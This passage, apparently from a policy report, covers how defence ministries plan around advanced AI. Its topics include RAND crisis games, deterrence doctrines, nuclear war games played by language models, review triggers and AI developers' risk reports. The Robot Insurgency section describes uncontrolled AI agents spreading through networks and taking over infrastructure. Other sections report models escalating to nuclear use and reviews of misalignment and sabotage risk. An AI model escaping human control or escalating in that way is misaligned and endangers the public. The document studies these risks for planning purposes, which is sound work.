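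The date comes from the weakest part of the assumption. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If downloadable models trail the best ones by about seven months, the gap one analysis found between Chinese and American models, a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 could be freely available by April 2027. The ministry's extra laboratory capacity would take two years to build, so it should start now, because waiting until such a model is available would leave it unprepared until 2029. The laboratories would also be useful in a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if the danger turns out to be small.

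Some findings should make the planner more worried before April. If independent testers found that a downloadable model gave help comparable to that of Mythos 5.1, the ministry should stop relying on safeguards. If the share of hazardous prompts that leading models refuse fell sharply, the ministry should check with the developers immediately. If a developer concluded that a model had crossed CB-2, stocks of treatments for known diseases would be less useful, and the ministry would need to put more resources into detecting unfamiliar ones.

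A new trial could justify changing the assumption in either direction if it used current models, gave volunteers more practice with AI and was large enough. If about 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded again, the researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If about half the internet group could complete the tasks, roughly 105 people in each group would be enough. A result like the forecasters' hypothetical 25 per cent against 5 per cent should lead to an immediate review of biodefence spending. If a large enough trial found no benefit from AI, the planner could restore something close to the original assumption, but only for the models tested.

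## Planning for escalation: crisis games and rival doctrines

Strategists cannot run an experiment to see how two nuclear-armed states would behave if one of them were about to build AGI, so they use games in which people or AI models play the leaders. Two doctrines for surviving a race to AGI rest on opposite assumptions about that behaviour, and a defence ministry may have to choose between them before anyone has tested either.

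### A record with few near misses

The United States has had a nuclear-armed rival since 1949, and no nuclear power has used nuclear weapons against another. This is weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, as the peaceful years under the Ten Year Rule were about the risk of war then. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 3.8 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of 77 years without one (0.962⁷⁷ ≈ 0.05). A risk a hundred times smaller is also consistent with the record.

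Near misses add a little evidence about how crises escalate. Historians have 43 hours of recorded meetings from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they cannot rerun it with a different president or worse luck. Kenneth Payne also raises the problem of survivorship bias in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Every confrontation between great powers that scholars can study ended without nuclear use, so the restraint leaders showed may be more fragile than it looks.

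A crisis over AGI would differ from all of these because leaders might disagree about whether a rival had AGI, what it could do, and whether a lead of a few months mattered, whereas in 1962 both sides knew roughly what a missile could do. No past crisis can settle how fast the race should go, and two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, disagree about it. Sarah Kreps argues that the period of uncertainty about AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because companies and states in a hurry neglect safety and security.

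### How a Day After AGI exercise works

RAND's Day After AGI exercises let people rehearse such a crisis. They adapt a format that, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used to study nuclear proliferation and attacks on information systems. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. Players need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours.

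The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their questions. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, then leads a debate about the country's aims and the options that the players' imaginary staffs have prepared. The players recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they debate again. Afterwards they reconsider their first recommendation, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

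Each crisis would also be a signpost that the world was moving towards transformative AI. A planner can use it to rehearse a response and to ask which assumptions in the current plan would already have failed.

A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts then compare several runs of the same scenario to find the judgements the debate depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans nobody had written. By about October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

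### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

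The players' choices depended on whom they blamed, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
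| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Rapid cooperation |

These responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to help shut down networks. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to trace an attack to its source. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. RAND calls these no-regret options, although isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean would still do some harm.

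All four groups also worried about further attacks and doubted that the government could switch off connected machines on a large scale. In the second turn, they all considered cooperation with China vital and wished that the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand. They also wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

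They lacked ordinary information, such as which infrastructure was most at risk, which machines they could turn off separately, and how much harm a shutdown would do to the economy. They also did not know what the AI agents wanted or how to communicate with them. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications the whole response depended on.

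Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of these were in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Because the groups were so different, their shared request probably does not reflect one profession's habits. But they were all responding to one story, which RAND wrote to emphasise loss of control and adjusted slightly between runs. Their agreement that the United States would need China's help applies to that crisis, in which the AI agents threatened everyone.

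### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

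Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed most sharply about how much it mattered to be first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's usual procedures, and the stronger their belief, the more seriously they considered steps that might make a crisis with China more likely. Those who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently,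 a problem the Pentagon's steering committee shares.

American policy thus depends on the assumption that moving first brings an advantage. The exercise revealed that assumption but did not establish whether it is true. A mathematical model of the race from RAND also depends on how the perceived benefit of being first compares with the perceived risks of accelerating.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions over four years of another game, Intelligence Rising, which explores possible AI futures. The facilitators saw AI races destabilise the simulated world and concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. However, the game's designers decide how dangerous racing is in it, so this recurring pattern may come partly from the rules.

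### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a doctrine of deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

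According to this argument, the first state to build AI that can rapidly improve itself might gain power over all the others. Its rivals would foresee this and could stop it, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres, and they would accept the consequences. Knowing this, no state would try to build such AI. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says the United States might threaten Chinese data centres if China were close to such AI, and that China or Russia could be expected to do the same to the United States.

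The second step is the easiest to criticise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the doctrine's designers acknowledge. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply but not a better training method. A state might therefore miss a real bid, or attack because of a false alarm.

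An invented example shows how much detection matters. Suppose a state values AI dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival sabotaged its attempt. If d is the chance that the rival detects and stops the attempt, the state should hold back only when 20d is greater than 100(1 − d), or when d is above about 83 per cent. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that sabotage might lead to war, which would make a failed attempt far worse. If the loss were 100 instead of 20, the state should hold back when the chance of being stopped is above 50 per cent.

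That reply is weaker if the stakes are as high as the doctrine assumes. A Lowy Institute essay argues that deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race, because a state may fear losing its sovereignty to the winner more than it fears destruction. The belief that the winner would dominate everyone else makes a threat of sabotage credible, but it also gives each state a reason to keep racing despite the threat.

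It would count heavily against MAIM if a state made an obvious bid for self-improving AI and a rival that knew about it and could interfere neither threatened nor attempted sabotage. If the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project are right, such a test could come in 2027. Restraint before then would not show that the doctrine works. As Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the essay collection, China's leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, so they may have no bid for rivals to deter and no wish to attack.

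### AGI Rideout

Mueller later co-wrote the main alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous race.

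Rideout works best if that expectation is wrong. The political scientist James Fearon gives the strongest reasons to think it is. To disarm a nuclear power, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all the defender's weapons at once, without having tested the attack in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon concludes that even a state with an extraordinary defence industry could not safely invade North Korea, or coerce it much. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

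The two doctrines lead to opposite advice about data centres. A rival has reason to attack when

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the leader's bid would otherwise succeed, s is the chance that sabotage would stop it, L is what the rival would lose if the bid succeeded, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose q is 0.5, s is 0.6, L is 100 and C is 10. The left side is 30, so the rival attacks. If the leader hardens and duplicates its data centres until s is only 0.15, the left side falls to 7.5 and an attack is no longer worthwhile. Under Rideout this is a success. Under MAIM it is a problem, because the leader can now make its bid with less to fear.

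The example also shows Rideout's main weakness. Mueller notes that reducing an attacker's chance of success deters only if attacking is expensive. If a cyberattack costs the rival 1 instead of 10, it is still worth trying at 7.5. Covert sabotage may cost little because retaliation is difficult when the victim cannot prove who did it. The defender also has to pay for defences in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, whether chip factories, power lines, software or researchers.

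Resilience can also slow progress, a serious objection for anyone who thinks being first is decisive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of competing successfully. This is persuasive for a long contest, in which a country that loses its only large data centre falls behind anyway, but less so if a few months decide the outcome. Brundage's concern about haste also remains, since a strategy that does not slow the race leaves companies with the same reasons to neglect safety.

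A lasting lead that rivals could not offset would count against Rideout. The clearest sign would be a state with AGI showing it could track nearly all of a rival's missile submarines. An earlier sign would be a widening gap between American and Chinese models. If that gap grew from about seven months to two years as AI took over more of the research, the first-mover advantage would look much more likely to last.

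Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes an intermediate position, proposing mutual restraint and assurance alongside resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurance addresses the other side's beliefs, which hardened buildings cannot do. Those beliefs matter because a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to become invincible may attack as readily as one who is right.

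Resilience is the more robust investment for a ministry that cannot tell which doctrine is correct. A second site and backup communications are useful after sabotage, an accident or a flood, whereas a threat of sabotage is useful only if the rival believes it and backs down. But if the first state to reach AGI wins everything, resilience might only delay defeat.

### Language models in nuclear crises

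Human players are expensive and hard to assemble, so some researchers have replaced them with AI models. Payne had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play 21 games as the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

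Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

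| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 95 per cent of the games, and both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signals and threats. The tactical figure may overstate the use of nuclear weapons, because Payne counted every action from a certain level upwards, and a threat of strategic attack ranks above that level. In one game Claude chose such a threat partly because it stopped short of using nuclear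 weapons.

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into the maximum one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, it also lost to every other model it faced. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, however, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

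These results are evidence about the models and cannot simply be transferred to human governments, because the outcome changed with the players. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and finished in 16 turns. A president can fear death, has to persuade colleagues and allies, and can wait. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

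Even as evidence about models, the numbers depend on the game's design. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

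League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than any tendency in the models does. Other researchers blame training texts full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by changing one feature at a time over hundreds of games, which is easy with AI players.

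The models' behaviour would matter directly if governments used them to advise leaders or run war games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. One danger is that a model that also acts as umpire could escalate a crisis without any player deciding to, for example by ruling that an ambiguous naval manoeuvre was an attack. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for faults in the models. This limit is sensible, and Payne's finding that a deadline could transform an apparently cautious model is an example of such a fault.

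### What games can establish

One good observation from a game with human players is enough to show that an option exists or that a plan has a gap. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups noticed that its communications might have failed, but this doesn't weaken the point, because anyone can check whether the government has a separate communications system.

The best reason to repeat an exercise with different people is that new players may think of problems the earlier ones missed. If one person in ten would think of a particular problem, a group of 13 has a 75 per cent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9¹³), and 50 players have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Groups drawn from one office would do worse, because their members tend to overlook the same things.

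Games are also good at revealing where authority is missing. The Robot Insurgency players wanted companies to shut down vehicles and robots, but did not know how the government could arrange this or how it would affect civil rights. Lawyers can work on those questions before a crisis. Some needs recur across scenarios. Players in both Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess AI systems quickly. Based on a later exercise about biological risks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

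RAND plans to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players the means to trace the attack quickly. If groups with this ability made different choices from groups without it, that would be some evidence that the ability was worth buying. It would not show that their choices were better, because nobody knows how those choices would have turned out in a real crisis.

Crisis games cannot show how likely real events are. Uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND wrote the scenario that way. Players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson warn that games give people a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Running the same game a thousand times would give a precise estimate of what players do in that game, but it would not fix either problem.

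The invented ministry's register lists one such result, in which some players in its crisis games ordered an attack on a data centre. If this happened in three games out of ten, the planners should not enter a 30 per cent chance of attack. They have learned that people in a rival's position might consider attacking, which is reason enough to keep the assumption under review. They still need other evidence to judge whether the chance exceeds 2 per cent, the level at which a second site would pay for itself.

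## How often to review, and what makes a review change a plan

A ministry can learn from a crisis game that a rival might attack its data centre, record the finding in its register of assumptions and never look at it again. To use such findings, it needs to decide how often to hold reviews and how a review will lead to changes in the plan. Earlier planners and forecasters differed on both.

| Plan or forecast | Interval | Evidence reviewed | Who could change it | Result |
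|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Ten Year Rule | One year | Opinions of ministers and service chiefs | The Cabinet | Ministers upheld it in 1931 and dropped it in 1932, after Japan attacked Shanghai |
| Australia's defence strategy | Two years, since 2024 | Regional forces and threats | The government | One revision, with more money and the same direction |
| Pentagon planning scenarios | Irregular | Shared scenarios, often out of date | Three offices, by agreement | The services left important assumptions untested |
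| Section 1535 committee | Three months | Forecasts of advanced AI | Its co-chairs, who have no duty to | No public sign of a meeting |
| Inland Empire water plan | Five years | Supply against demand, with a preset threshold | The agency | In simulations, failures fell from 120 futures to about 30 |
| AI 2027's forecasts | About three months | New test results and surveys | The forecasters | Four revisions in under a year |

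Frequent reviews did not reliably produce change. British ministers reviewed their assumption every year and renewed it even after it had become false. The water agency needed to review its plan only every five years, because its rule defined how large a gap mattered and required the agency to correct it. The AI Futures Project revised its dates most readily, but editing a forecast on a web page is easier than changing a ministry's plan, which may mean breaking a contract. Six cases are too few to prove much, and the water result comes from a simulation.

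Popper explains why defence reviews in particular change so little. Once the American services have negotiated and approved a set of scenarios, they are relieved and don't want to reopen it, because a new condition might count against one service's programme. Junior analysts know how shaky their sources are, but the summaries that reach their leaders leave out most of that doubt. Offices set up to look further ahead tend to decline unless the operational units come to want their work.

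AI regulation has a similar gap. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act. Governments could change all four, but none of the frameworks specified what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also work badly. A planner can agree with them and still name a few findings that would require someone to decide whether to change the plan.

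### Actions with an expiry condition

In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for naming such findings. The method comes from water management, where engineers build flood defences to last for generations without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Planners identify the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting its objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when those conditions arrive the action's sell-by date, which varies between scenarios even though the conditions stay the same.

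Suppose a dyke can cope with a sea-level rise of up to 50 centimetres. It will last 100 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, but only 50 if it rises 10 millimetres a year. A replacement takes 15 years to plan and build, so work has to start when the sea has risen 42.5 centimetres in the slow case and 35 in the fast one. Planners who don't know which case they are in can set the trigger at 35 centimetres. If the sea turns out to be rising slowly, the new dyke will be ready 15 years before it is needed.

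Planners then draw the possible actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Where one action expires, they can switch to another. Some choices close off later ones, as when a town builds houses on land that a wider dyke would need. The map helps planners find first steps that keep later options open. Assumption-based planning also prepares for failure, but it does not plan the full sequence of replacements in advance.

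The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the whole plan every ten years. After the first full review, it issued an updated plan in 2023 that brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The updated plan also calls for a decision by 2040 on how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

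That review changed the plan without a flood to prompt it. The plan already linked dates to conditions, which helped. If the sea is rising faster than expected, engineers can calculate how many years of use a wall has lost, and nobody has to admit that the original plan was a mistake. The ten-year interval also suits the lead time, since it is a third of the 30 years between the decision on the barrier and the completion of the work. For an action that takes 12 months, the same proportion would give a review every four months.

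### Setting a trigger for the second data centre

The invented ministry can use the same reasoning for its second data centre, which takes 12 months to build and one month to approve. Suppose the site must be ready when coding uplift reaches 20, the level at which Daniel Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder. If the amount of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, as in his median forecast, the trigger is:

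Trigger = 1 + (20 − 1) ÷ 2^(months needed ÷ 5)

The number of months the ministry needs is the sum of the lead time, the decision time and the review interval. The interval counts because uplift might pass the trigger the day after a review, and nobody would notice until the next one. With quarterly reviews, the total is 12 + 1 + 3 = 16 months, or 3.2 doublings. Dividing 19 by 2^3.2 and adding 1 gives a trigger uplift of about 3.1. With annual reviews, the total is 25 months, or five doublings, and the trigger falls to about 1.6.

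In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo put uplift in August at 2. Counting from then, uplift would pass each trigger on these dates:

| Review interval | Months needed | Trigger | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring | 13 | 4.1 | April 2027 |
| Three months | 16 | 3.1 | January 2027 |
| Six months | 19 | 2.4 | October 2026 |
| One year | 25 | 1.6 | April 2026 |
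| Two years | 37 | 1.1 | April 2025 |

By August 2026, a ministry that reviewed its plan once a year would already have been late. A ministry that reviews less often has to commit earlier, on weaker evidence. If it committed at an uplift of 1.6, it would be spending the money while researchers still disagreed about whether AI was speeding programmers up much.

The trigger also depends on the doubling time. If that is 3.5 months, the quarterly trigger falls to about 1.8, so even a ministry with quarterly reviews should have started before August. If it is eight months, the trigger rises to about 5.8. Planners who use a median doubling time also accept roughly an even chance that the site will be late. A more cautious ministry would calculate the trigger from a shorter doubling time, much as the dyke builders chose 35 centimetres. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent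 chance of arriving by January 2027. No review interval could have helped if it arrived that early, because the site takes 13 months.

The ministry should also recalculate the trigger at each review. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November imply an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. Subtracting 13 months gives the end of November 2026, two months before uplift would have reached 3.1 according to the August figures.

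### RAND's triggers and its doubts about tripwires

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. It reviews the ways people forecast AGI and finds none with a record that would justify relying on a particular year, but it treats the general shift towards earlier dates as informative. In one large survey of AI researchers, repeated after a year, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The report recommends tracking several indicators as evidence arrives, because any single one may mislead.

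They also want decision-makers to set concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete multiweek software engineering projects on its own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off.

Yet a later chapter warns against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Sarma and colleagues add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

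Officials can follow both pieces of advice if a trigger obliges them to reassess the plan but leaves the response open. But British ministers had a duty to reassess in 1931, and they simply reaffirmed the rule. A stronger trigger would require a decision by a set date, with written reasons if the plan stays the same. It could also release a small sum for a hedging action approved beforehand, so that some work can start while officials debate the larger response.

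Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that AI companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure file "if-then" plans with a public authority. Each plan would describe the organisation's thresholds, its intended actions and the resources set aside for them. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act. Mengesha also suggests bonds that an organisation would forfeit if it reached its own threshold and did nothing. Companies have reason to resist these proposals, because a published threshold limits their freedom to change course when competitors have not made the same commitment.

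Sarma and colleagues think it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is reasonable for education or basic research, but wrong for the ministry, whose engineers' contract runs to the end of 2028 and whose laboratories would take two years to expand.

### Has AI met the two triggers?

The first trigger does not specify a success rate or the kind of project, so when it is met depends on what planners assume about both. If two weeks means 80 hours of a skilled person's work, METR's time horizons provide a rough check. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours in January 2027. Starting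 from the top of the interval gives March 2026, and starting from the bottom gives May 2027.

Newer models have not made the answer clearer. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A careful planner would record the first trigger as possibly met. A firmer answer requires giving AI real projects, as the ministry does in its quarterly test.

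The second trigger has a better claim to have been met, at least at one company. In July METR (2026) estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic with a simple economic model:

Researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is how many times as much code researchers produce with AI, and β is the share of their time that coding used to take. With M at 8 and β at one half, uplift is √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code. METR gave reasons this estimate might be too high. In a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to AI doing 64 per cent of the work, and an uplift of 2 to 50 per cent. But producing more code is not the same as doing more research, and RAND's trigger includes no rule for counting research that people and AI do together.

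Anthropic's threshold is more precise but also disputed. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

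METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thought it already had. As evidence on the other side, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration drops from about 2 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

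No measurement of research speed is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Whoever sets a trigger should therefore also decide who will make the measurement and what to do when the result is within the margin of error of the threshold. The ministry could treat the trigger as met in such cases. That would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable where the first response takes few resources.

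### What developers' risk reports can supply

Governments can also get regular evidence from developers. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and the law does not require any action in response to their findings.

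Anthropic's public reports come less often but give outsiders more to examine. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered models in use in summer 2025 and appeared with an outside review by METR. Anthropic issued further reports in February and August 2026, and in August it raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from very low to low. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new thresholds for automated research and biological weapons, so readers can't simply compare verdicts from one report to the next.

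The outside reviews have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in the February report did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

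In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes also agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict that the risk was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on how well training or safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not remove anything.

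A verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities may stop being true when Anthropic trains a better model, even if the next report is months away. A government that relies on the verdict should ask Anthropic which result would make it invalid.

The evidence is also old by the time anyone can read it. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared 16 weeks after that cutoff, on 5 November. If coding uplift had been 2 in July and the amount above 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been about 2.7 when the review came out. A planner should therefore date each piece of evidence by its measurement date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic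 removed it to avoid helping other developers.

### Do frequent updates make better forecasts?

The best evidence comes from a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. *Small Steps to Accuracy*, a 2020 paper by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, analysed more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 questions from the tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. The least skilled tended either to repeat their first estimate or to make rare, large changes.

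This does not show that updating more often makes forecasters more accurate. Frequent updaters were also more open-minded and looked at more information, which could explain their accuracy. Forecasters who made small changes got much of their advantage from better first estimates, which needed less correction. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to training, which improved accuracy, and analysis by Atanasov and colleagues linked part of that improvement to smaller updates. This is some evidence that smaller updates help, but the organisers did not randomly assign forecasters to make them. If a ministry told its officials to revise every estimate each quarter, they might update more often without doing the reading that made frequent updates useful.

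Forecasts of AI progress can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete about half of software tasks lasting 24 hours, up from about five hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. An organisation that reviewed its plans once a year might have kept using the forecast for another ten months.

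Even committed forecasters do not always keep to a schedule. In April the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecast dates every quarter. The next update came four and a half months later, partly because the group was finishing another scenario. The November update followed in less than three months, mainly because METR had released important evidence. A ministry will probably need both a fixed review date, so that other work does not delay the review, and the right to call a review early.

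### Noise, staff and stop-start buying

A good reason not to review everything each quarter is that more tests produce more false alarms. The ministry's quarterly software test is triggered when at least 5 of 20 projects succeed. If AI's true success rate stays at 10 per cent, this will happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30 per cent with eight quarterly tests, compared with 8 per cent with two annual tests.

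The ministry can reduce this problem by running another 20 projects whenever a test reaches the trigger. If nothing has changed, the chance that both tests reach it is about 0.2 per cent. A second test also makes real changes harder to catch, so it makes sense before ending a contract but not before calling a meeting. At a true success rate of 30 per cent, one test reaches the trigger 76 per cent of the time, but two in a row do so only 58 per cent of the time.

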